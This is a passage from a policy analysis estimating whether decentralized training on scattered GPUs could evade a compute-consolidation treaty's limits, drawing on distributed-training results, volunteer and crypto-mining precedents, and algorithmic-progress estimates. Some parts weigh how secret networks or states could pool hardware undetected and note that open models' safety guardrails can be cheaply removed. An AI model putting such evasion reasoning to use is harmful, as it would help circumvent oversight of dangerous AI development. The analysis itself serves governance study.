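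The batch-size results suggest that very large numbers of replicas could do worse than the table indicates. The best total batch grows more slowly than the number of replicas, so each replica should get less text per step as replicas are added. For a model of 10 billion parameters and 10,000 replicas, the formula for the best batch size gives each replica less than one passage of 2,048 tokens. If every replica processed a full passage anyway, the total batch would be too large and would waste some computation. Larger models have larger best batch sizes, so they could use more replicas.

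Model size is also the main reason to think the table is too pessimistic, because the penalty for scattered training shrinks as models grow. With eight replicas, the loss was 3.9 percent higher than in ordinary training for the smallest model but only 1.1 percent higher for the 2.4-billion-parameter one. On the study's scaling curve for ordinary training, those differences correspond to factors of 2.2 and 1.25 in computation. At 10 billion parameters, four replicas needed only about 6 percent more computation, and two replicas did slightly better than ordinary training. The figure of 1.5 is thus roughly an average over models much too small to cause concern.

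*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) found that training with eight replicas matched ordinary training on standard tests for models of 2, 5 and 9 billion parameters. Test scores are a less sensitive measure than loss, so a 10 or 20 percent computation penalty could have gone unnoticed.

Avraham and colleagues made the most direct measurement of e in a real network. In July 2026, they reported on Pluralis-8B, a model of 8.6 billion parameters that contributors trained over the internet, mostly on gaming cards. The network processed 4.2 tokens per trillion operations of rated capacity, 63 percent of the rate for H100s in one cluster. Since a model of this size needs about 52 billion operations per token, the network reached about 22 percent of its rated speed and the cluster about 34 percent. In the formula for training time, u would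 be 0.34 and e would be 0.63, or slightly less after allowing for the small reported loss of quality.

A value of 0.5 therefore seems fair for a few dozen replicas. For 10,000 replicas, the table's 0.1 to 0.15 is a reasonable central guess, but anything from 0.03 to 0.4 is plausible.

### Mixing old and new chips

The hardware outside a consolidation agreement would be a mix of A100s, H100s and many different gaming cards. In ordinary training, the fast chips would wait for the slow ones at every step. Decoupled DiLoCo, which Google DeepMind published in April 2026, largely removes this problem.

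Each group of chips, called a learner, trains at its own speed without stopping to wait. A central program collects updates from the learners that are ready and waits briefly for others that are nearly done. It gives more weight to updates from learners that have processed more text. A learner that drops out gets the current model when it returns.

Douillard, Rush and colleagues tested this on a 2-billion-parameter model with two generations of Google's chips, TPU v6e and TPU v5p. The slowest learners were 18 percent slower than the fastest, and the team added another 10 percent of random variation. When every learner had to wait for the others, the chips did useful work 84 percent of the time, and the model averaged 54.4 percent on text tests. With the new method, learners never waited, and the average was 55.3 percent. Without the grace period, it fell to 51.4 percent, and results on image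 tests were far worse.

The method also tolerates chip failures well. In simulations with 1.2 million chips that each failed about once a year, eight learners did useful work 88 percent of the time. Ordinary training did so 58 percent of the time, even when it could continue on the surviving chips.

*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), from Google DeepMind, also reports training a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. Training was more than 20 times faster than with conventional synchronization. In tests with Google's Gemma 4 models, average accuracy was 64.1 percent, compared with 64.4 percent for conventional training.

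Those links are still 30 to 80 times faster than a typical home upload connection, and the learners were groups of well-maintained data-center chips. A speed difference of 18 percent is also small compared with the range in the remainder, where an H100 is about three times as fast as an A100 and an RTX 5090 about fifty times as fast as a GTX 1060. The closest evidence for such a mixture comes from Avraham and colleagues' tests with a 1-billion-parameter model, in which speed differences of up to ten to one did not make training worse. Training got worse only when fewer than about 85 percent of machines took part in each averaging step.

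Age alone would not keep old accelerators out of a training run. The slowest gaming cards would probably stay out, but they add very little to the total computing power.

### The largest actual runs

Companies already train leading models across several sites. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) cites GPT-4.5 and Gemini 1.5 as examples. It calls this distributed training, because one organization controls all the hardware, and reserves "decentralised" for networks in which many owners contribute. The two use similar methods, but a company can buy fast links between its sites, so decentralized runs are the better guide to what scattered hardware could do.

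The table compares three of them with models that Meta and the research project LLM360 trained in single clusters. Each FLOP figure is six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge with four options per question, so guessing scores 25 percent. The scores come from Lidin and colleagues, who tested every model in the same way.

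| Model | Trained | Parameters | Tokens | FLOP | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | over the internet | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | 32.7% |
| Consilience (first run) | over the internet | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 | 24.2% |
| Covenant-72B | over the internet | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | 67.1% |
| Llama 2 7B | in one cluster | 7 billion | 2 trillion | 8 × 10^22 | 41.7% |
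| LLM360 K2 | in one cluster | 65 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.5 × 10^23 | 65.5% |
| Llama 2 70B | in one cluster | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10^23 | 65.6% |

Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-1 was trained on up to 14 servers with eight H100s each. It scored clearly worse on the MMLU benchmark than Llama 2 7B, which was trained with about 40 percent more computation. On Epoch AI's broader capability index, it was about level with Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, a small model from the same period trained with a similar amount of computation. Nous Research's Consilience did no better than guessing on MMLU, although its training used five times as much computation as INTELLECT-1's.

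Covenant-72B is much better. It scored slightly above both large cluster-trained models, K2 and Llama 2 70B, on MMLU and a few points below them on some other tests. On HellaSwag, for example, where a model picks the most plausible ending to a short description, it scored 80.6 percent, compared with 82.9 for K2 and 84.3 for Llama 2 70B. After further training for conversation, it solved 63.9 percent of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, while K2's chat version solved 79.0 percent.

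The comparison makes the method look somewhat better than it is. Llama 2 dates from 2023, and developers have since learned a lot about choosing training text, so a model from 2026 should do better with the same computation. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is uncontrolled because the data and training recipes differ. The result shows that a decentralized run can produce a decent large model, but not how much computation the method wasted.

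None of Covenant-72B's hardware would have been exempt under MIRI's draft, because each participant needed at least eight B200 chips. On average, 17 participants contributed to each round. The run used about half of the draft's training limit.

Training Pluralis-8B, a newer model, on 500 billion tokens took 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP, a twentieth of Covenant-72B's total. About 330 machines, most of them with gaming cards, contributed over 40 days, with more than 600 arrivals and more than 600 departures. The network split the model into seven stages so that each machine held only one. This is the best evidence that gaming cards can train a model too large for any one of them, though 8.6 billion parameters is less than a tenth of the size that would be usual at the training limit.

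Epoch AI calculated in December 2025 that decentralized runs had grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for the largest runs overall. They were still about a thousand times smaller than the largest. Growth since INTELLECT-1 looks slower. Covenant-72B used eight times as much computation about 15 months later, or roughly fivefold growth a year. (Epoch AI's own range for the largest decentralized runs of 2025 goes up to 6 × 10^23, which would make recent growth slower still.)

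Epoch AI expects that slow connections will not stop this growth soon. It estimates that stronger compression would have let INTELLECT-1's network train a model eight times larger. At the usual ratio of text to parameters, that would take 64 times the computation, or about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. Covenant-72B came close to the estimated model size, with 7.2 times as many parameters as INTELLECT-1, but used barely more text. Epoch AI cautions that developers have not yet tried many of these methods at scale or in combination, and that some will fail. In a MIRI study, *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) found that networks of small clusters could pass existing training thresholds, at a cost that rises steeply with scale.

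### Why reinforcement learning tolerates slow links

The runs in the table were all pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers now also use a lot of computation for reinforcement learning, which teaches a pre-trained model to solve problems through trial and error. The model writes many attempts at each problem, a program scores them, and training makes the better attempts more likely.

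Most of the computing in reinforcement learning goes into generating the model's attempts at problems, which machines can do without exchanging data with each other. Each machine needs a recent copy of the model and sends back only text. An attempt of 10,000 tokens is about 40 kilobytes, while an uncompressed gradient for a model with 32 billion parameters is 128 gigabytes. Generating attempts also takes far less memory than updating the model, about 2 bytes per parameter instead of 16.

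Machines that generate text for reinforcement learning have to download new versions of the model. At 2 bytes per parameter, a 32-billion-parameter model is 64 GB, which takes about 17 minutes to download at 500 Mbps. In asynchronous reinforcement learning, the machines lose little time because they keep generating text with an older version, typically two to five updates behind, while the next one arrives.

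Prime Intellect used this approach in 2025 to train INTELLECT-2, starting from an existing model with 32 billion parameters. Machines across the internet generated the attempts, and a smaller group of machines updated the model. Generating the attempts took about four times as much computation as updating the model, so only about a fifth of the work needed good connections.

Kryś and colleagues cite later tests in which INTELLECT-2 seemed to do worse than the model it started from. They say it is unclear whether decentralized training caused this, since reinforcement learning in general has had similar problems. Prime Intellect trained its next, larger model, INTELLECT-3, in a central cluster.

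Reinforcement learning also needs a capable model to start from. Scattered hardware would be better suited to exceeding the draft's limit on further training of existing models than to training a new model from scratch, because e would be higher and the run could be a tenth the size of one at the general training limit.

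## How much scattered hardware has ever been brought together

Past projects that pooled scattered hardware give the best evidence for p, the share of the remainder that joins one training run. Volunteers once committed perhaps 0.2 percent of the world's graphics cards to a single project, and a project that paid participants once attracted 8 percent or more. Both projects were legal and much easier to join than a training run. For a run that breaks a consolidation agreement, a reasonable range for p is 0.001 to 10 percent, with 0.1 percent as a middle value.

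### Volunteers for medical research

Folding@home volunteers lend their computers to simulate how proteins move, so that researchers can look for new drug targets. When the project turned to the coronavirus in early 2020, it grew from about 30,000 devices to over a million in less than three months, without paying the owners. Zimmerman, Porter and colleagues (2021) explain in *SARS-CoV-2 Simulations Go Exascale to Capture Spike Opening and Reveal Cryptic Pockets* that people who felt helpless liked having something they could do.

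Epoch AI puts the project's peak speed at 2.43 × 10^18 FLOP/s. At that speed, a network could do about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, similar to the amount used to train GPT-4 and Llama 3.

A real training run on the same machines would have reached about a tenth of that. The headline speed counts the operations that ordinary processors would need to run the graphics cards' simulations, according to *Over 2 exaflops!*, a thread on the project's forum. Figures in AnandTech (2020) show that this conversion doubled the March 2020 total from 0.77 × 10^18 to 1.55 × 10^18 FLOP/s. Both totals also included every device that had returned results in the previous 50 days, even if it had since stopped running.

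Zimmerman and colleagues counted only devices active within three days and found about 280,000 graphics cards at the peak. They cautiously assumed that each card performed 1.7 trillion operations per second, a third of the speed of a good gaming card from 2014. Together the cards would equal roughly 500 H100s at the assumed speed, or 1,400 at the speed of the gaming card. A network rated at 10^18 FLOP/s would do about 2 × 10^24 FLOP in 100 days if it achieved 22 percent of its rated speed, as the network that trained Pluralis-8B did. That is twice the training limit in MIRI's draft.

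The number of cards is a better basis for p than their speed. No good count exists of the graphics cards in use in 2020, but if there were 120 to 240 million (the low and central figures for today), Folding@home had 0.12 to 0.23 percent of them. If Folding@home had the same number of today's average cards, they would equal about 11,000 H100s.

Training would probably attract a smaller share, because Folding@home requires very little of its volunteers. It divides each problem into pieces that computers can work on independently for tens of minutes to a few days. A computer contacts the project's servers only at the start and end of each piece, so a slow connection hardly matters. For this reason, Kryś and colleagues warn against applying the project's raw speed directly to AI.

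### What payment can mobilize

Until September 2022, owners of graphics cards could earn money by mining Ethereum, a cryptocurrency. Their cards competed to solve numerical puzzles, and the network rewarded the winners with new coins. The number of guesses that all miners make per second is the hash rate, which anyone can estimate from public data. It gives a rough count of the cards:

1. Just before mining ended, the network made about 900 trillion guesses per second.
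2. An RTX 3080, a fast gaming card from 2020, makes about 95 million.
3. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 9.5 million cards.
4. Many miners had older and slower cards. If the average was 45 million guesses per second, there were 20 million cards.

Tom's Hardware's *Ethereum's Merge Completed Without a Hitch, GPUs Are Free* (2022) gives both totals and considers 20 million more likely. The peak was slightly higher, at more than 1,000 trillion guesses per second early that summer, according to 2Miners (2022), a company that organizes miners into groups. But CCAF, a finance research center at the University of Cambridge, notes that some miners used chips built only for mining, so the true number of graphics cards was lower. Hashrate Index (2022) valued all the mining hardware at $8 billion, or $400 for each of 20 million cards, which is a believable price for a used card.

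Twenty million cards would be 8 percent of an installed base of 240 million, or 17 percent of a base of 120 million. If each was about as fast at training as an RTX 3060, together they equaled half a million H100s and had several hundred times the computing power of Folding@home's cards. Many of the twenty million were probably slower than an RTX 3060.

The miners' motive was clearly money. Before the change, an RTX 3080 earned about $2.30 a day. At that rate, miners across the network earned about $22 million a day, or $8 billion a year. Afterwards, Tom's Hardware ran a quick test with popular mining software, and the best alternative it found earned an RTX 3090 $0.65 a day, less than the $0.80 of electricity the card used. Hashrate Index expected only about 16 percent of the equipment to move to other cryptocurrencies.

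An organizer would need a similar amount of money to rent as many cards for training. Ethereum did not have to raise this money because it paid miners in new coins that it created and other people wanted to buy. A training network could also issue coins, but they would keep their value only if buyers expected the model to be worth something.

Mining was also easier than training for a scattered network, because miners' cards did not have to exchange large amounts of data and any card with enough memory to hold one file of a few gigabytes could take part.

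Bitcoin, the largest cryptocurrency, has attracted even more investment. Epoch AI estimated that the network has about $30 billion of equipment and buildings, based on its hash rate and what one mining company pays per unit of hash rate. The same money would pay for an AI data center drawing about a gigawatt, enough for a training run of 3 × 10^27 FLOP. But Bitcoin miners use chips that can do only one calculation and can't train a model, so Bitcoin shows how much money a scattered network can raise but doesn't add to the AI computing power outside an agreement.

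### Networks that train models today

Existing training networks are tiny by comparison. In December 2025, Epoch AI named Templar the largest active one, with an effective speed of 9 × 10^17 FLOP/s. Templar's operator, Covenant AI, used it to train Covenant-72B.

That speed seems to be more than ten times too high. According to Lidin and colleagues, about 17 participants in the Covenant-72B run each processed about 12 million tokens per round, and a round took about 21 minutes. At six operations per parameter per token, their combined speed was about 7 × 10^16 FLOP/s. It could not have been much higher at any point, because the team accepted at most 20 contributions per round.

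Epoch AI's own comparisons support the lower figure for Templar's speed, 8 × 10^16 FLOP/s. Epoch AI suggests that the largest networks could grow 30-fold to match Folding@home, or 3,000-fold to match the money invested in Bitcoin. Folding@home's headline speed is 30 times the lower figure but less than three times the higher one, 9 × 10^17 FLOP/s. If the lower figure is right, a leading AI data center does effective training about 4,000 times as fast as Templar did, whereas Epoch AI's comparison gives 300 times.

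Templar paid participants in cryptocurrency and let anyone with suitable hardware join. An average of only 24 participants were active at a time, and at least 70 took part over the run. Participation was lower than planned, so the team had to extend the training schedule. One obstacle was that each participant needed eight B200 chips, which few people own.

Pluralis-8B is a better guide to what owners of gaming cards might do. Training it took 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP over 40 days, with the hardware running at 22 percent of its rated speed, which implies hardware equal to about 35 H100s. That is 0.0003 percent of the 12 million H100-equivalents that would remain outside the agreement if every state joined, according to the central estimate. Most owners have probably never heard of these networks, so the figure is a poor guide to how many would join if they had a strong reason.

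### Whether the networks can catch up

Epoch AI concludes that training frontier models over the internet is technically feasible, but decentralized networks are unlikely to gather enough chips for it this decade. If decentralized runs kept growing twentyfold a year and the largest runs fivefold, the thousandfold gap between them would close in about five and a half years, in 2031.

The growth may well stop before then. Epoch AI thinks larger networks and longer runs could together increase the size of a decentralized run by 50 to 5,000 times, leaving room for three to six years of growth at the current rate. At twentyfold a year, however, that increase would take only 1.3 to 2.8 years. Even after a 5,000-fold increase, decentralized runs would be about a twentieth the size of the largest ones, which would have grown too.

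More recent news does not suggest rapid growth either. If the record had grown twentyfold a year from Covenant-72B in March 2026, it would have reached about 4.5 × 10^24 FLOP by December. Instead, Covenant's team left the network in April, according to BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026). The new operators planned a model with a trillion parameters, but the model described in Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic-I 10B* has 10 billion. In May a developer demonstrated training on a model with 176 billion parameters, but with only four machines, Victor reports in *Bittensor This Week*. After its 40-billion-parameter run, Nous Research chose to train several models in parallel (*The Next Phase of Psyche*), which divides a network's computing power among them.

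Jake Brukhman, who runs a cryptocurrency investment firm, is much more optimistic. His *You Don't Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* (2026) describes decentralized networks as a third competitor that is closing the gap faster than the United States or China. The long-run growth rates support his claim about speed. But rapid growth from a very small base is common, and Kryś and colleagues found that the companies behind these networks had raised only about $145 million by mid-2025, an amount Ethereum miners earned in a week.

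The experts quoted in Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* doubt that scattered training would escape notice. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study the governance of computing power, argue that only about a dozen companies own enough chips for a frontier model, even counting all their sites, so governments can easily watch them. Ege Erdil of Epoch AI thinks the internet is too slow and unreliable for training such a model on ordinary computers, though he is unsure whether this also applies to reinforcement learning. Covenant-72B has since weakened the argument about slow connections. The argument about ownership still holds. After consolidation, none of the remaining owners would have nearly enough chips, so a large run would need a great many owners or a state.

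Falling behind the frontier matters less under a consolidation agreement, because the agreement would stop the frontier from moving. The training limit is only about twice the compute used to train Covenant-72B, so a network would not need to grow a thousandfold to break the agreement.

### Participation under a ban

All of these networks found their members by recruiting openly, which a ban would make illegal. Folding@home had news coverage and a public website, and Ethereum had a public market price. Templar kept its records on a public blockchain, and its participants shared their updates through storage at a single company, Cloudflare. Authorities could quickly close such a network or join it to identify the members.

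Secret networks have trouble growing because every new member might expose them, on purpose or by accident. If each member has a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing so during the training run, a network of 100 has a 90 percent chance of staying secret, one of 1,000 has a 37 percent chance, and one of 10,000 has almost no chance. The 1 in 1,000 figure is only an illustration, but any similar risk would keep a secret network far smaller than Folding@home.

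A thousand members with one RTX 5090 each would together have about 200 H100-equivalents, or 0.002 percent of the remainder. If each instead ran an exempt cluster of eight H100s, they would have 8,000, or 0.07 percent. The second case seems much less likely, since universities and companies own most such clusters and have more to lose than a hobbyist.

A ban would give some people a stronger motive to pool their hardware. Kryś and colleagues say decentralized AI aims to give everyone access and offset the dominance of large companies, and its supporters might see a ban as confirming their fears. Some also want to build networks with no central organizer, which authorities could not stop by arresting one group. No training network had managed to work without a central organizer when Kryś and colleagues wrote in 2025.

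A state could get far more hardware than a secret network because it could requisition chips. If a state with 5 percent of the world's exempt hardware took half of the data-center chips in small clusters and a tenth of the gaming cards, it would have about 75,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.6 percent of the remainder. At the same rates, a state with a quarter of the hardware would have 375,000, or 3 percent. A state could also put the chips in one building, which would avoid most of the losses of scattered training but create an illegal cluster that inspectors might find.

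Requisitioning gaming cards would be hard to hide from other governments, because even the smaller state would be taking more than a million of them, mostly from people's homes. The data-center chips would be quicker to collect because they have far fewer owners, but they provide only a third of the total in this example.

| Case | Closest precedent | Participation rate | H100-equivalents, from a remainder of 12 million |
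|---|---|---|---|
| Secret network of 1,000 owners | none | 0.002% to 0.07% | 200 to 8,000 |
| Open network of volunteers | Folding@home | 0.12% to 0.23% | 14,000 to 28,000 |
| Requisition by one state | none | 0.6% to 3% | 75,000 to 375,000 |
| Open network that pays | Ethereum | 8% to 17% | 1 million to 2 million |

Reaching the high value of 10 percent would require large payments and governments that ignored the ban, so it is close to a ceiling. The low value of 0.001 percent, about 120 H100-equivalents, is still more than three times the hardware behind Pluralis-8B. The middle value of 0.1 percent is the geometric mean of the two and slightly below Folding@home's share. A secret network would probably bring together less than that, and a determined state more.

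## How much computation a dangerous model would need

Nobody knows how much computation it takes to train a dangerous model. Reasonable guesses run from 10^24 FLOP, the training limit in MIRI's draft, to more than 10^27, the scale of the largest runs of 2026. Someone who starts from an openly released model might need 10^23 or less. These figures are the possible values of C in the formula for training time. They all fall as algorithms and training data improve, by a factor of 3 to 20 a year according to most estimates. A ban on research would slow this decline by an unknown amount.

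### Why nobody can calculate the figure

Developers can predict fairly well how a model's loss will fall as they use more computation in pre-training, but loss doesn't measure what the model can do. To predict that, MIRI points out, a forecaster would have to connect loss to test scores and then test scores to real-world abilities, which is notoriously hard. The predictions also apply only to fixed algorithms and data, and developers keep improving both.

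The figure also depends on the kind of danger. The draft's main purpose is to prevent superintelligence, which it defines as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody has trained such a model, so there is no training run whose computation could be measured. A much less capable model could still do serious harm, for example by helping an amateur make a biological weapon or by doing AI research that speeds up the development of its successors.

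One reader of MIRI's post on the thresholds thought that 10^20 FLOP, about what a single H100 can perform in a day, might be enough for superintelligence. No government could enforce a limit that low, and the reader concluded that no plan should depend on one. Scher and colleagues give some indirect support for low figures because they note that people learn from far less data than present models do, so much more efficient algorithms probably exist. But nobody has found these algorithms, and the other candidate figures assume methods close to today's.

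### From 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP

Scher and colleagues chose 10^24 FLOP because they expect models trained with that much computation and the algorithms of mid-2025 to be harmless, and they wanted to leave some margin for later improvements. The margin is about threefold, measured against DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train and was near the state of the art in August 2025.

Much larger training runs had already taken place. The largest known run, according to Epoch AI, was for Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025. It used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The table compares Grok 4 with other models, using Epoch AI's figures. The last column gives each model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests.

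| Model | Released | Training FLOP | Multiple of the training limit | Capability score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 21 | 126 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | 500 | 147 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 66 | 150 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 4 | 146 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 6 | 148 |

Epoch AI calls its computation figures for Grok 4 and GPT-5 speculative because neither developer has published enough detail. The scores are uncertain by several points, so the last four models perform roughly equally, even though their training computation differs by a factor of more than a hundred.

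The figures for the largest models of 2026 are rougher still. A forum post, *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, estimates the frontier at about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP, probably for a model called Mythos 5, and projects 2 × 10^28 by 2028. If training compute grew fivefold a year from Grok 4, the rate in Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), it would reach about 5 × 10^27 FLOP by the end of 2026.

A model has to be very large to make good use of that much computation. *My picture of the present in AI* puts the right size for a run of 10^27 FLOP at about 1.2 trillion active parameters and at least 5 trillion total parameters. Training 5 trillion parameters at 16 bytes each takes 80 TB of memory, so more than sixty exempt clusters would have to work together to hold one copy of the model.

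### The case for a looser limit

Because Grok 4 has not caused a catastrophe, some critics of the draft conclude that its limits are too strict. By one calculation, an unmonitored cluster of 64 H100s, four times the size limit, would still need about 50 years to repeat a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, even after a tenfold improvement in algorithms.

Grok 4's record is weaker evidence for this than it looks. About half a year after its release, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.5, which scored about the same with one eighty-sixth of the computation. If Grok 4's level of capability is safe, the amount of computation known to be safe by January 2026 was only about 6 × 10^24 FLOP. That would justify raising the training limit sixfold, but not 500-fold. This comparison is extreme, since many people believe xAI used a lot of computation to make up for inefficient methods. But Kimi K2.5 also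 came within two points of GPT-5 with one eleventh of the computation.

The tenfold allowance for better algorithms would also run out in one to two years if algorithms improve at the rates researchers have estimated.

MIRI's own reply is mainly about uncertainty. A limit that is too low would deprive the world of some useful models, whereas one that is too high could be disastrous. MIRI also thinks that the best models may already be close to some dangerous capabilities. By late 2025, AI companies were saying that they couldn't rule out their models giving novices substantial help with biological and chemical weapons. The companies' own tests no longer provided clear reassurance, though the companies weren't saying that the models do give such help.

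MIRI had only anecdotal evidence that AI was speeding up AI research. Some data are now available, but they measure use more than results. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at market prices, was recently doubling about every month. In August 2026, a quarter of new mathematics preprints acknowledged using AI, up from 4 percent in April, and 6 percent credited it with a substantial contribution to the research.

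Evidence of actual harm is harder to find. Polls by Epoch AI and Ipsos in June and September 2026 found no detectable rise in the share of American adults who had experienced a cyber incident since the launch of Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5. Polls can detect a wave of ordinary fraud, but they can't measure the risk of a rare disaster. The lack of observed harm also comes partly from models that companies control. Scher and colleagues note that many developers watch for users who seem to be working on biological weapons. Nobody would monitor the users of a model trained in secret this way.

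On balance, the critics are right that models trained with 10^24 FLOP in 2025 were far from dangerous enough to cause a catastrophe. The evidence supports a limit a few times higher, but only if algorithms stop improving.

### Starting from an open model

Anyone who wants a capable model can start with an existing open one. The draft limits further training of such a model to 10^23 FLOP, which is less than 2 percent of the computation that went into Kimi K2.5.

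The starting point is already high, because the best open models are only months behind the best closed ones. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports an average lag of about four months since January 2026. Epoch AI's earlier measurement gave three months. The average gap in 2026 was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. At the frontier's recent pace of 14 points a year, 8 points would take about seven months, so the true lag may be somewhat longer than four. Kimi K2.6, which anyone could download from April 2026, scored 152, slightly above GPT-5.

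The lag in hacking ability is similar. Epoch AI put it at six to seven months in October 2026, with the Chinese model GLM-5.3 leading the open models. The United Kingdom's AI Safety Institute found a lag of four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). According to the same article, users can also remove an open model's guardrails, the training that makes it refuse dangerous requests. Removing them changes the model's behavior without teaching it new skills, so it should take far less than 10^23 FLOP.

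Limits on training can only prevent dangers that need a better model than the ones already in circulation. If existing open models are good enough to help with a weapon, then C for that danger is close to zero, and the remainder would matter because people could run those models on it.

It is unclear how much 10^23 FLOP of further training could improve a model, because few developers publish how much computation they use for this stage. Some past improvements were large. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a review of the research, cites a 2023 study in which a single improvement to later training usually helped as much as multiplying training computation by 5 to 30. Early reasoning models, which learned to work through a problem before answering, gained about tenfold on tests of science and mathematics.

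Another gain of that size would make Kimi K2.5 about as capable as a model trained in the same way with between 3 × 10^25 and 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP. But the developers of current open models have already used the known techniques, so repeating them would produce a much smaller gain. A large gain within the limit would probably require a new discovery.

A developer could also train a new model on text that an existing one produces, a technique called distillation. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 percent of the original model's performance with 3 percent of its training computation. Under the draft, the new model would presumably fall under the general training limit of 10^24 FLOP instead of the stricter one. The draft defines a training run as a process that adjusts a model's parameters, so the computation used to produce the text might not count. Distillation mostly transfers abilities that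 the older model already has, so it can help a developer match existing models with less computation but is a poor way to surpass them.

### The cost of experiments

The figures for C so far cover only the final training run. Developers first test ideas on smaller models, generate training data and train models they never release. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares the cost of final runs with total spending on R&D computation at three companies.

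| Company | Research and development computation | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax (late 2024 to late 2025) | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai (mid-2024 to mid-2025) | $216 million | 12.3% |

The totals for MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese companies, come from documents they published before selling shares in January 2026. Denain and Wu estimated the cost of the final runs from the FLOP in each run, the rental price of chips and the likely utilization. MiniMax's share is especially uncertain because the video model Hailuo 02, which could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million, accounts for about 40 percent of the company's training total. Without the company's video models, the share would be about 12 percent.

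Total spending was therefore roughly four to ten times the cost of the final runs. The ratio in FLOP is probably smaller, because chips are idle more of the time during experiments than during final runs.

Copying should take less computation than inventing, because a company behind the frontier can read publications, study competitors' models or train on their output. Denain and Wu mention Anthropic's report that MiniMax had extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Anthropic's model Claude, which might explain MiniMax's higher share. But Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's, and three companies are too few to establish a pattern. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* treats both Chinese companies as evidence that followers still have to run many experiments of their own.

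A secret project that repeated a published training method might need little more computation than the final run. A project trying to go beyond existing models would probably need several times as much. Training on scattered hardware would require more still, because nobody has a tested method for doing it at this scale. But the experiments would be hindered little by scattered hardware, because each is a separate job and owners of exempt clusters could run many of them without connecting their chips to anyone else's.

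### How fast the requirement falls

Scher and colleagues cite a threefold yearly fall in required computation from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), in which Anson Ho and colleagues studied pre-training between 2012 and 2023. A 2025 analysis by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker also found a threefold yearly fall. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price users pay for a given test performance fell five- to tenfold a year, or about threefold after removing the effects of competition and cheaper hardware. In 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed that the yearly fall in computation was about fourfold, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*.

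Other recent estimates are much higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) places models on a common scale even if they never took the same tests. Its main method gives sixfold a year, and two alternatives give tenfold and twentyfold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates 16-fold to 60-fold a year, using models from 2023 to 2025.

| Estimate | Fall per year | Uncertainty range | What it measures |
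|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 | pre-training |
| Whitfill and colleagues | 3-fold | 2 to 40 | mostly pre-training |
| *The Price of Progress* | 3-fold | none given | cost of running models |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6-fold | 2 to 50 | mostly pre-training |
| Epoch AI's review | 10-fold | 2 to 50 | all training |
| MIRI | 20-fold | 2 to 200 | all training |

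The last two rows are overall judgments, which take other evidence into account as well as the authors' own calculations.

For each level of capability, MIRI takes the models that each reached that level with less training computation than any earlier model, and draws a line through them. The estimated yearly fall in the computation needed ranges from twofold at one level to 30,000-fold at another. The overall figure is 16-fold using the median and nearly 60-fold using a weighted average.

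A critic commenting on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* argued that such a wide spread shows the method is unreliable. The critic also thought the method overstates progress, because developers tune newer models more closely to the tests. Newer models also do more computation when they answer, which shifts part of the computing load from training to use.

The two sides nevertheless made similar forecasts. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, released in September 2025, took about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train. The critic expected that by September 2026 somebody would match its score with around 3 × 10^23 FLOP, a 13-fold fall. The top of the critic's 80 percent range was 10^24 FLOP, the draft's training limit. So even a skeptic of the high estimates thought it likely that, within a year, somebody could train an equally good model within the limit, although the limit would have ruled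 out DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp itself.

All of these estimates rest on weak data. Developers rarely publish their training computation, and tests become too easy within a few years. The statistical models also tend to assume that every developer has equally good methods at a given time. Epoch AI accepts in its review that correcting this error could make one of the estimated rates of progress up to nine times slower. A direct comparison of two models implies a more modest gain of two- to fivefold a year. OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b took about as much computation to train as GPT-3 did in 2020, and it does far better on the MMLU test.

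The right rate depends on whether anyone has already reached the dangerous level. If so, a secret project can use distillation and knows that the goal is achievable, so tenfold a year is a reasonable guess. For a level beyond all existing models, distillation helps much less, and threefold a year seems safer.

### Whether the gains hold at small scale

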